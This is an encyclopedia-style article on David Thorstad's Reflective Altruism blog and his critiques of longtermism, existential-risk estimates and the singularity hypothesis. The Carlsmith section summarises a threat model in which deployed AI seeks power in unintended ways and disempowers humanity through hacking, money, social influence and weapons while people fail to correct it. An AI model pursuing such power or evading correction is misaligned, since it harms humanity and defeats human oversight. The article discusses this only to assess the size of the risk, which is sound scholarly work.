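# Reflective Altruism: David Thorstad's critical blog on longtermism and AI risk

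## The blog, its author and the ideas it criticises

Reflective Altruism is a blog by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He started it in December 2022 to criticise some of the views and practices of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Much of the blog concerns longtermism, the view that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Thorstad also disputes the high estimates of existential risk that many effective altruists accept. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other posts discuss the movement's money, culture and habits of argument.

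Thorstad does not call himself an effective altruist, though he likes much about the movement and has worked alongside its members for years. In his first announcement, he told readers that he did not want to ridicule effective altruism or help to destroy it, and that he would consider the blog a success if it helped others do good better.

### From charity to the far future

The movement's starting point is hard to object to. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who founded it, described it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as a set of practical questions, such as which charities help people most per dollar and which careers do the most good. Those questions led many members to global health, where, Thorstad told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), about $5,000 can save a life.

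Longtermism extends the aim of helping people to those not yet born. Its defenders usually argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that our actions can affect how their lives go. In MacAskill's weaker version, improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In stronger versions, it is by far the most important thing anyone can do now. Thorstad told Haimes that he mostly argues against the stronger versions, and that he disagrees less as the claim gets weaker. He agrees that the future matters, but doubts that shaping the far future should come before work on poverty, global health and the treatment of animals.

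A reader of the first announcement asked Thorstad why anyone should separate existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, since both are very bad. He replied with the standard longtermist answer that a catastrophe could ruin the lives of billions of people alive now, but so many more people might live later that losing all of them would be many times worse.

Longtermists use expected value to compare a certain benefit with a small chance of a huge one. To calculate an action's expected value, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For example, an action with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people and a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives.

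A very large future population can dominate this sum. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to one of Thorstad's papers, cites an estimate that 10^52 people (a one followed by 52 zeros) could live very good lives in the future. At $5,000 a life, health charities could save 200,000 people with a donation of $1 billion. If the same money, spent on preventing extinction, lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion, or 10^-12, the expected gain would be 10^52 × 10^-12 = 10^40 lives, which is 5 × 10^34 times as many. Even if the estimate of the future population is 10^30 times too high, the expected gain would still be ten billion lives, or 50,000 times as many as the health charities could save.

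That is why small reductions in existential risk can seem to outweigh everything else, and why many longtermists hold what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. The multiplication is correct, but the example assumes that people who escape extinction once will keep escaping it long enough for 10^52 future lives to be lived. It also assumes that somebody can tell a grant that lowers the risk by one in a trillion from one that does nothing or does harm.

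Such doubts may not be enough to stop the argument. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad quotes a defence that says even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, however many credible models point the other way. In the example, 1 percent of 10^40 lives is 10^38 lives. By this reasoning, a critic who was 99 percent sure that the longtermist model is wrong could still have to act as if it were right.

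### Thorstad and the Global Priorities Institute

Thorstad studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College, taught mathematics at a high school in Massachusetts, and then went to Harvard for a doctorate. According to *David Thorstad CV*, he received the doctorate in May 2020, began a postdoctoral fellowship at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford that July, and became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt in August 2023. He came to longtermism through the Oxford post, where working on it was one of his duties. He told Haimes that he kept working on it because the idea had a lot of influence and he thought it important to get right.

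The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018. According to its *History of GPI*, it brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to work on questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and that universities had mostly neglected. Its first director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism" with MacAskill, a standard academic defence of the view. So Thorstad developed his objections in daily contact with some of the people he disagreed with. He helped organise eight of the Oxford workshops on global priorities research, and in 2023 ran a reading group at the institute on critiques of effective altruism.

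The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported that the London School of Economics had received $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures for a Global Priorities Research Group. Two philosophers from the Oxford institute, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, lead the group, which will work mainly on the large-scale challenges of transformative AI.

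Thorstad also works on bounded rationality, which he described in an interview with the American Philosophical Association (APA, 2020) as the study of what rationality demands of agents with limited cognitive resources and abilities. Oxford University Press published his book on the subject, *Inquiry under Bounds*, in 2024. His work with Mogensen combines the two fields by studying choices under deep uncertainty, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. They assess the advice to look for an option that does well enough across many possible futures, rather than the one with the highest expected value.

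Thorstad also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. It is an open-access volume with 30 chapters by supporters and critics. The first chapter is Greaves and MacAskill's case for the view Thorstad opposes.

### A critic who grants the premises

Many objections to longtermism start from a moral disagreement, such as the view that we owe little to people who do not yet exist, or that the duty to repair past injustice overrides any duty to the far future. Thorstad calls these "one-shot" objections because each is supposed to refute longtermism by itself. He told Haimes that he usually distrusts them. Longtermism looks plausible at the outset, so a single premise that could refute it has to be very strong, and many people will reasonably reject that premise.

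His own approach is to give his opponents most of what they ask for in ethics. He accepts, or has sympathy with, each of these views:

- consequentialism, which in its simplest form ranks actions by how good their outcomes are;
- totalism, on which the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it, so that adding happy people makes the world better;
- the maximisation of expected value;
- fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous enough good can outweigh a certain modest good.

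Thorstad later recalled that when he arrived in Oxford, people widely thought that anyone who held this package would almost inevitably end up a longtermist. He has spent much of his time since then trying to show that they need not. He offers many overlapping objections rather than alleging one fatal flaw, and each is meant to need only modest assumptions about ethics or the world. He is collecting them in a book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*.

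Because Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning, longtermists cannot dismiss his criticism as a difference in values. But accepting it also makes his case harder to argue. A critic who rejects fanaticism can refuse to be moved by 10^40 expected lives. Thorstad cannot, so he has to show that the real number is dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. The argument from a 1 percent chance is also a much bigger problem for him than for a critic who never accepted expected value.

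Thorstad does not say in his papers how improbable he thinks the longtermist assumptions are. He explained why in a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. When he writes for effective altruists, who like to put personal probabilities on their claims, he tries to be as precise as he can. In journals he calls an argument "inconclusive" and lets readers decide how badly it has failed. He thinks that if a paper put the probability of some longtermist assumption at 10^-100, readers would rightly object that nothing in the paper supported that figure. This is a fair account of academic norms, but readers still need the probability to calculate expected value.

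According to the same comment, most of Thorstad's academic readers think even less of the positions he criticises than he does. The most common reason journals reject his papers is that referees or editors consider those positions too weak to deserve an answer. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* turned down his paper on power-seeking AI partly because the editor worried that publishing a rebuttal would make the arguments look more scientific than they were.

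### How the blog runs

Thorstad announced the blog on the EA Forum under the name "Ineffective Altruism" but changed the name within about five months. He told readers that the old name had come across as much harsher than he intended and gave people the wrong idea of how serious the blog was. He said it also overlapped with earlier online arguments that he had not known about and wanted no part in. He finished moving the site to reflectivealtruism.com in 2024.

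Thorstad first planned to write two or three short posts a week, but readers did not want a long argument in small pieces. He switched to one post a week, often of 3,000 to 5,000 words, and arranged the posts in numbered series that can run for years. He also added audio versions made with text-to-speech software. In 2024, after moving to Vanderbilt, he cut back to one post every two weeks because he was no longer confident of keeping up the quality. He has been reluctant to publish the posts on the EA Forum himself because he wants some distance from the movement, but he is glad when others do, and an unofficial account now shares them there.

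The blog costs very little to run. In a 2023 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, Thorstad put his yearly expenses at $250 for web hosting, $200 for text-to-speech and $100 for Twitter. He asked for $1,000 to cover two years, with no salary for himself. He warned donors that if they believed existential risk was very high in the near term, "I might be among the worst people ever born." Within 12 hours he had received $2,000 through Austin Chen of Manifund. Chen disagreed with much of the blog but thought it useful for keeping longtermist causes honest, though he added that $1,000 might have been a better amount.

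The movement has given larger sums to Thorstad's academic work. The Centre for Effective Altruism paid for events he helped to organise in 2022 and 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, funded his paper on power-seeking AI. He acknowledged in *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)* (Thorstad 2026) that he was still receiving money from that fund in 2026.

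That post dates from March 2026. On 1 January 2026, the unofficial account shared another post, which criticises the timeline forecast behind the "AI 2027" scenario. It is the twentieth part of a series on exaggerated risks.

### The series

The blog's central series restate Thorstad's academic papers in plainer language. He treats the blog as outreach for his academic work, and in *Blog update* (2024) he rated much of that work significantly above his blogging. "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" follows a paper published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023 as "High Risk, Low Reward". In this series, Thorstad asks whether reducing existential risk is still so valuable if the risk is as high as many longtermists believe, and whether they can defend its value by supposing that the danger will soon pass. "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" shares its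 title with a 2024 paper in *Ethics*, a leading journal in moral philosophy. "Against the singularity hypothesis" accompanies a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, and "The scope of longtermism" accompanies one accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

In "Exaggerating the risks", the blog's longest series, Thorstad goes through published estimates of the danger from climate change, engineered pandemics and AI. A shorter series, "Harms", covers harms that efforts to prevent extinction might cause, such as increased surveillance or slower technological progress. "Billionaire philanthropy", "Belonging", "Epistemics" and "Human biodiversity" are about the movement itself, and the last of these deals with the influence of what Thorstad regards as a modern form of race science. Another series discusses *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a book of critical essays by activists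 and scholars, several of whom start from traditions quite distant from his, such as feminist care ethics.

Thorstad uses some series mainly to pass on other people's ideas. In "Academics review *What we owe the future*" he discusses reviews of MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism, including one by Richard Chappell, who found much to like in it. "Papers I learned from" began with Harry Lloyd's defence of giving somewhat less weight to benefits merely because they come later. It then covered a paper in which Richard Pettigrew argues that, on some leading theories of risk-averse choice, longtermist reasoning could favour hastening extinction over preventing it. Thorstad gave the next instalment to Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk, two philosophers who disagree with Pettigrew.

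In the series "Getting it right", Thorstad praises effective altruists. He began with their generosity, which has led some to donate an organ to a stranger, then discussed the well over a billion dollars they have committed to global health and the scale of their ambitions. The fourth part is about how they treat their critics, and one of his examples is the Manifund grant that paid for his blog.

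## Does reducing existential risk have astronomical value?

Longtermists get their huge estimates of value by multiplying a small reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of lives that might follow. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how many lives would follow if existential risk is as high as many longtermists believe. He calls their belief existential risk pessimism and, for concreteness, puts the risk at 20 percent per century. He argues that greater risk usually makes prevention less valuable, although one would expect the opposite.

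### What one safer century is worth

He begins with a simple model from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, because at a constant risk r humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk.

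For example, if the risk is 20 percent, a 10 percent cut raises the chance of survival by 0.02. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2 percent, the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.002, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than v, the value of one century.

If 10^52 people will live in the future, a $1 billion grant that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10^40 lives. The same grant is worth only 0.05 of a life if there are ten billion lives in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century.

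Thorstad then tries assumptions that should make reducing risk more valuable on the pessimist's view. If we compare equal cuts in percentage points, pessimism lowers that value even further. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 percent, but 0.05v when it is 20 percent. If later centuries are far better than this one, with value growing as the square of time, a 10 percent cut is worth about five million v at a risk of 0.02 percent per century, but only 4.5v at 20 percent. Even an action that cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v to the pessimist.

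### The time of perils

The pessimist's best way out is to suppose that the danger will pass. On the time of perils hypothesis, an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Let the risk be r for N centuries and r_l ever after. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

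Everything before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The rest is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

If r = 0.2, f = 0.1 and N = 5, the gain during the dangerous centuries is about 0.07v, and the value of the safe future is multiplied by 0.0082. If the risk then falls to 1 percent per century, the safe future is worth 99v and the total gain is about 0.9v. If it falls to one in 10,000, the safe future is worth 9,999v and the total gain is about 82v. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, the total gain is only about 0.1v, even with a later risk of one in 10,000, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. So for the gain to be large, the pessimist needs the danger to end soon and the later risk to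 be tiny.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall. One is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. He grants that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Most of the pessimist's risk comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to escape. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future.

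The economic argument is better, and Thorstad counts it among the best. Some economists think pollution follows a "Kuznets curve", first rising and then falling as a society grows richer, because rich people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in 2020. In his model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it, and under a range of conditions a society that divides its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists fear most come from new technology rather than consumption, and that research on safety can itself be dangerous. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. Societies also don't divide their resources optimally, since each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

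Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that they give few details, so he tests particular virtues, including unity and patience. If humanity became fully united, a world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as China's or India's government does, since each country holds more than 15 percent of the world's population. Even for a country with 5 percent, the increase would be only twentyfold. That would be a real improvement, but far smaller than the fall in risk that the pessimist needs. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

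Most defenders now argue that aligned superintelligence would end the danger, but those replies leave this argument out. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote and sets it aside as too large for the paper. The EA Forum entry *Duration of the time of perils* lists researcher Carl Shulman's reasons to expect lasting stability. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Cheap local production would let supply chains regrow after a disaster. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement, and then to stay there.

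If that happened this century, N would be 1, and the 10 percent cut worth 82v in the example would be worth 200v. Much of today's risk could also come from the arrival of advanced AI itself, a danger that people have to get through only once. But aligning the AI would not be enough, because the AI, or whoever controlled it, would also have to hold down every later threat for an immense time. Many people who work on AI risk are gloomy about alignment, which makes this an awkward argument for them to rely on. Still, Thorstad's points about Mars, economic growth and civic virtue do not count against it, so the paper does not refute the most important version of the hypothesis. Chappell reports that Thorstad finds it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligence might make the world radically safer, and calls that a failure of imagination.

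### Three mistakes in the moral mathematics

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad turns from models to longtermists' published estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, for a total of 10^16 lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 10^8 lives.

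Thorstad replies that this confuses the cumulative risk over a billion years with the risk in one century. Humanity must reduce the risk to about two in a million per century, and keep it there, to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years. That risk is roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. The change Bostrom calls tiny therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

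The objection is much weaker if the danger is temporary. When Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, made it on his blog, one reader supposed that humanity faces ten centuries at 10 percent risk and then a risk of one in a million per century. The reader gave this picture a probability of just 5 percent. Cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million would then be worth roughly 20,000 lives. (The reader's own figure of 70,000 is a few times too high.)

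Neglecting background risk, meaning risk from all sources other than the one an intervention addresses, also affects practical cost-effectiveness estimates. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, assuming it would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent. They took the future to contain 10^16 years of human life, and their most favourable estimate was about 13 cents per year of life saved. But humanity could escape a pandemic and still die out from something else. Assuming a total risk of 20 percent per century, Thorstad raises the cost to $50. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, which he thinks is more realistic, the cost rises to $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. For another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, his adjustments raise the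 cost from $31 to about $60,000 per year of life.

Longtermists also tend to work out how many people a planet or galaxy could support and assume that it will be full, even though fertility falls as countries grow richer. MacAskill pictures the future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, or two to three of these figures. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline, since fertility is falling among them too and children do not reliably copy their parents.

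Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a discussion that Mathers (2025) started with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. He argued that low fertility is not stable, because selection will probably raise it again unless someone actively prevents that. He added that many people would like to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that no group is clearly opposed. Thorstad's demographic evidence does not cover digital minds, and he leaves them out of his calculations. Thorstad also remarks that a digital population designed to value expansion might be much more likely than a human one to fill the available space.

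The philosopher Christian Tarsney has the most careful model on the other side. He compares two ways to spend $1 million: on health, for a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, or on raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that settlers then spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The longtermist option is better if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34 percent per century. Thorstad changes the model so that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new world before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145 percent.

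But Tarsney also averages over uncertainty about these numbers, and the longtermist option then looks robust to anyone who simply maximises expected value. He adds that on some plausible views of the world, this result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, so a longtermist may have to accept fanaticism. Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less here than the two thresholds suggest.

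### How many decisions are longtermist?

In "The scope of longtermism", Thorstad asks how often the best available option is also the best for the long-term future. He thinks this is rare, for three reasons. The effects of most actions fade quickly, which he calls rapid diminution. The long-term effects that remain are often so hard to predict that the good and bad ones cancel out in expectation, or "wash out". And there may be actions with huge long-term benefits that no one has thought of, which he calls option unawareness. He allows exceptions, such as the Spaceguard Survey, an American programme to find dangerous asteroids.

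In the discussion that Mathers began, the economist Philip Trammell says he thinks the exception defeats the argument. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that a donation to one of two groups that support asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as the best health charity does in the short run. Since anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to those groups, Trammell concludes that every such decision is a longtermist one, however many other projects wash out.

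Other readers objected that hardly any longtermists give to asteroid monitoring, and that defending it does not justify spending on AI. One added that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that it protects a much shorter future if AI is as dangerous as longtermists say. Trammell called these reasonable grounds for doubting Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, but noted that Thorstad had not used them. If the estimate is right, Trammell's reply succeeds on the narrow question of where to give a dollar. It does not support the causes that receive most longtermist money, and Trammell did not claim that it did.

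### How probable is the time of perils?

Most replies to Thorstad come back to the time of perils hypothesis. Chappell objects to Thorstad's dismissal of it. An early version of *High risk, low reward* called the hypothesis "probably false", and the published version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. But Chappell's argument from a 1 percent chance implies that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* supports Chappell with a remark by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to put the chance that humanity survives a billion years either very high or very low.

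The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes the same point with larger numbers. If there is a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that people who escape one catastrophe will live to reach it, prevention becomes 100 times less valuable. A 1 percent chance that people will try to fill the universe reduces its value by another factor of 100. The combined reduction, a factor of 10,000, is small compared with 10^52 possible lives. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a doomed civilisation could create immense value in 10,000 years, and that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. A commenter replied that every action would then have infinite expected value, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

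Whether 1 percent is enough depends on how much the money lowers the risk. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a $1 billion grant, assuming ten billion lives per century and a current risk of 20 percent. The grant lowers this century's risk by one in a trillion in one column and by one in 100,000 in the other, which Greaves and MacAskill suggest as a lower bound for carefully targeted spending on AI safety. The same money would save 200,000 lives through health charities.

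| Risk per century | Lives gained if the grant cuts risk by one in a trillion | Lives gained if it cuts risk by one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 percent | 0.05 | 500,000 |
| Falls to one in 10,000 after five centuries | 41 | 410 million |
| Falls to one in a billion after five centuries | 4.1 million | 4.1 × 10^13 |

If the grant reduces existential risk by only one part in a trillion, a 1 percent chance of the safest future is worth 41,000 lives, and the health charities do more good. To favor the grant, a longtermist must then also assume a much larger future population. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about AI, the grant does more good than the health charities even if the risk never falls, though not by an astronomical margin. Thorstad allows for this, and accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

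Thorstad replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog on his blog in December 2025. He called their move the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people assign a doubtful claim a modest probability, without giving new evidence for it, and then rely on the high stakes to make it important. He says anyone can argue this way. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 10^-100, however high the stakes, because there are so many incompatible stories about the far future that most of them must have tiny probabilities.

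Longtermists need a version of the time of perils hypothesis that combines several strong claims: existential risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1 percent, or even 10^-15.

Thorstad also doubts that longtermists can keep answering his objections one at a time. In *Beyond Longtermism* he follows a strategy of "shedding zeroes", in which each objection takes some orders of magnitude off the value of longtermist projects. He told the podcast *Bio(un)ethical* that audiences tend to answer each objection separately. One person grants him eight orders of magnitude for his objection about population, another grants him nine for his objection about the time of perils, and both remain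 longtermists. He wants them to apply both reductions together.

How much this reduction matters depends on the starting figure. If longtermist projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude better than their rivals, as he supposed on the podcast, losing 17 orders of magnitude makes them worse than those rivals. If the grant is worth 10^40 lives, the same loss leaves 10^23, still vastly more than 200,000. The losses may also overlap. A world with aligned superintelligence could be both very safe and full of digital minds, so multiplying the two discounts would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

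Repeated discounts matter more to someone who rejects fanaticism and ignores very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore those below 5 × 10^-16, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure of one in 100,000 is well above that. Thorstad replies that the chance of a longtermist's best case can still fall below Monton's threshold once it also depends on the time of perils, high present risk and disputed moral theories. Pettigrew's work raises a separate difficulty, because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a long, miserable future may be worse than none. In their published reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all.

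Chappell replied to the gambit post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1 percent to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true probability negligible. Thorstad explained why he leaves personal probabilities out of journal papers. He added that academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and advised Chappell to argue about the substance instead of inventing elementary fallacies. But Chappell had complained that readers of the paper would think longtermism was in trouble if the time of perils was merely unlikely; he had not asked for Thorstad's personal probability. The paper's text supports Chappell's complaint. David Mathers, who had started the earlier discussion, reread the paper and agreed that it did not make the point clear, though he doubted that Thorstad had missed it.

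The harder disagreement is about which probabilities to start from. Thorstad thinks that a strong claim about the far future deserves a negligible probability until somebody argues for more. Chappell thinks this biases the argument in Thorstad's favor, since some of Thorstad's own assumptions about what cannot happen look just as strong to him. Mathers noted that the time of carols is a poor comparison, because nobody wants it, whereas people generally do not want to die and will keep trying to make themselves safer. The time of perils also covers many different histories, so it can be more probable than any one of them. But even if a safe future is fairly likely, a donor may find it very hard to make it likelier. Vasco Griló, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suspected that most efforts to prevent extinction would only postpone it slightly, and knew of no model that showed otherwise.

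The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the probability of an early, deep and lasting fall in existential risk. Mathers would probably side with Chappell against anyone who put that probability below one in 10,000, but he was far from sure that Thorstad was wrong to go lower. Neither Thorstad nor Chappell has derived a figure.

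## Are the risks from climate change, pandemics and AI exaggerated?

When Thorstad argues against existential risk pessimism, he grants for the sake of argument that the risk is high, but he thinks it is much lower than pessimists believe. In "Exaggerating the risks", he examines the evidence for each published estimate, and when he finds little, he recommends a far lower figure. Lower figures would also undermine the time of perils hypothesis, which depends on the present danger being large.

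### Climate change and engineered pandemics

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad mainly objects that nobody has described a likely way for warming to kill everyone or ruin civilisation for good. He draws on a 2022 report by John Halstead, a researcher within effective altruism, who struggled to build any model that put the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000. The best reply is that Ord's figure also covers a permanent collapse short of extinction and allows for serious mistakes in climate models. That is a reasonable case for caution, but it means the figure is a personal judgement about unknowns and climate research cannot confirm it. Thorstad told Haimes that climate change is still very bad, and that people who would neglect it because it is not an existential risk are also wrong.

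Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and MacAskill reports that experts he knows typically put the chance of one that causes extinction at about 1 percent. Thorstad replies that a pathogen would have to spread almost everywhere, kill nearly everyone it infected, defeat every countermeasure and reach isolated communities, and that very few people capable of making one would want to. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave a far lower figure than Ord. Ord's defenders can answer that past pandemics are a poor guide, because natural pathogens did not evolve to kill every host and someone could design one to do so. Thorstad is equally doubtful that language models have changed much. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without language models, but the models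 it tested are now far out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, though such help would still fall far short of enabling them to kill everyone.

Ord's figures rise from 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks to 1 in 10 for AI, and the evidence is thinner for the risks he rates higher. Thorstad calls this pattern "regression to the inscrutable" because concern shifts from dangers that people can check against evidence to those they can't. He takes it as a warning, since good evidence, where it exists, has tended to lower the estimates. But humanity has already survived natural risks for a very long time, so any large risk would probably come from something new, about which there is little evidence. Ord's figures would therefore show the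 same pattern even if they were accurate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is easier to examine because it breaks its estimate into six claims about the period to 2070. It gives each claim a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65 percent |
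| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80 percent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40 percent |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

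The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent.

Thorstad mainly disputes Carlsmith's claims about power-seeking and disempowerment. Carlsmith supports the power-seeking claim by arguing that power helps with almost any goal, that developers can't yet specify or check a system's goals, and that competition will push them to deploy it anyway. For disempowerment, he lists means a system might use, such as hacking, money, social influence and weapons, and argues that people may fail to correct the problem as the systems grow stronger. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad objects that this list does not show how AI could disempower all of humanity, let alone by 2070. He says that even deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so a string of financial disasters and misfired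 weapons is not enough.

Because the probabilities of the claims are multiplied together, disagreement about a few of them can change the total enormously. Thorstad, who reviewed the report, put the total at 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million, while another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at 65 percent. Lowering the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40 percent to 4 percent would only reduce Carlsmith's original total to 0.5 percent, so Thorstad has to be very confident about several premises. Defenders of high estimates also object that splitting an outcome into many steps can make it look too improbable, because people seldom assign any step a probability close to 100 percent.

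### What the singularity hypothesis claims

Thorstad's most detailed work on AI concerns an older argument, that machines will become powerful by improving themselves. As he states it, the singularity hypothesis has three parts: the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through self-improvement, this growth will accelerate, and the accelerating growth will continue until it causes a fundamental break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

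"Accelerating" is a strong claim here because it means that the proportional growth rate itself rises. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years, but its proportional growth rate would stay constant. Most versions of the hypothesis assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A famous 1960 model similarly forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026.

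Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence and that the mere possibility of such growth is not enough.

His second reason is that ideas become harder to find. Each $1 billion of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the US in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, as Moore's law describes, the semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

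The third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New chips also need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat.

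Finally, Thorstad argues that more computing power brings diminishing returns in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

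### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the hypothesis with a "proportionality thesis" that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when discoveries were easiest, and that one point on a curve can't show that the curve will keep rising. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work.

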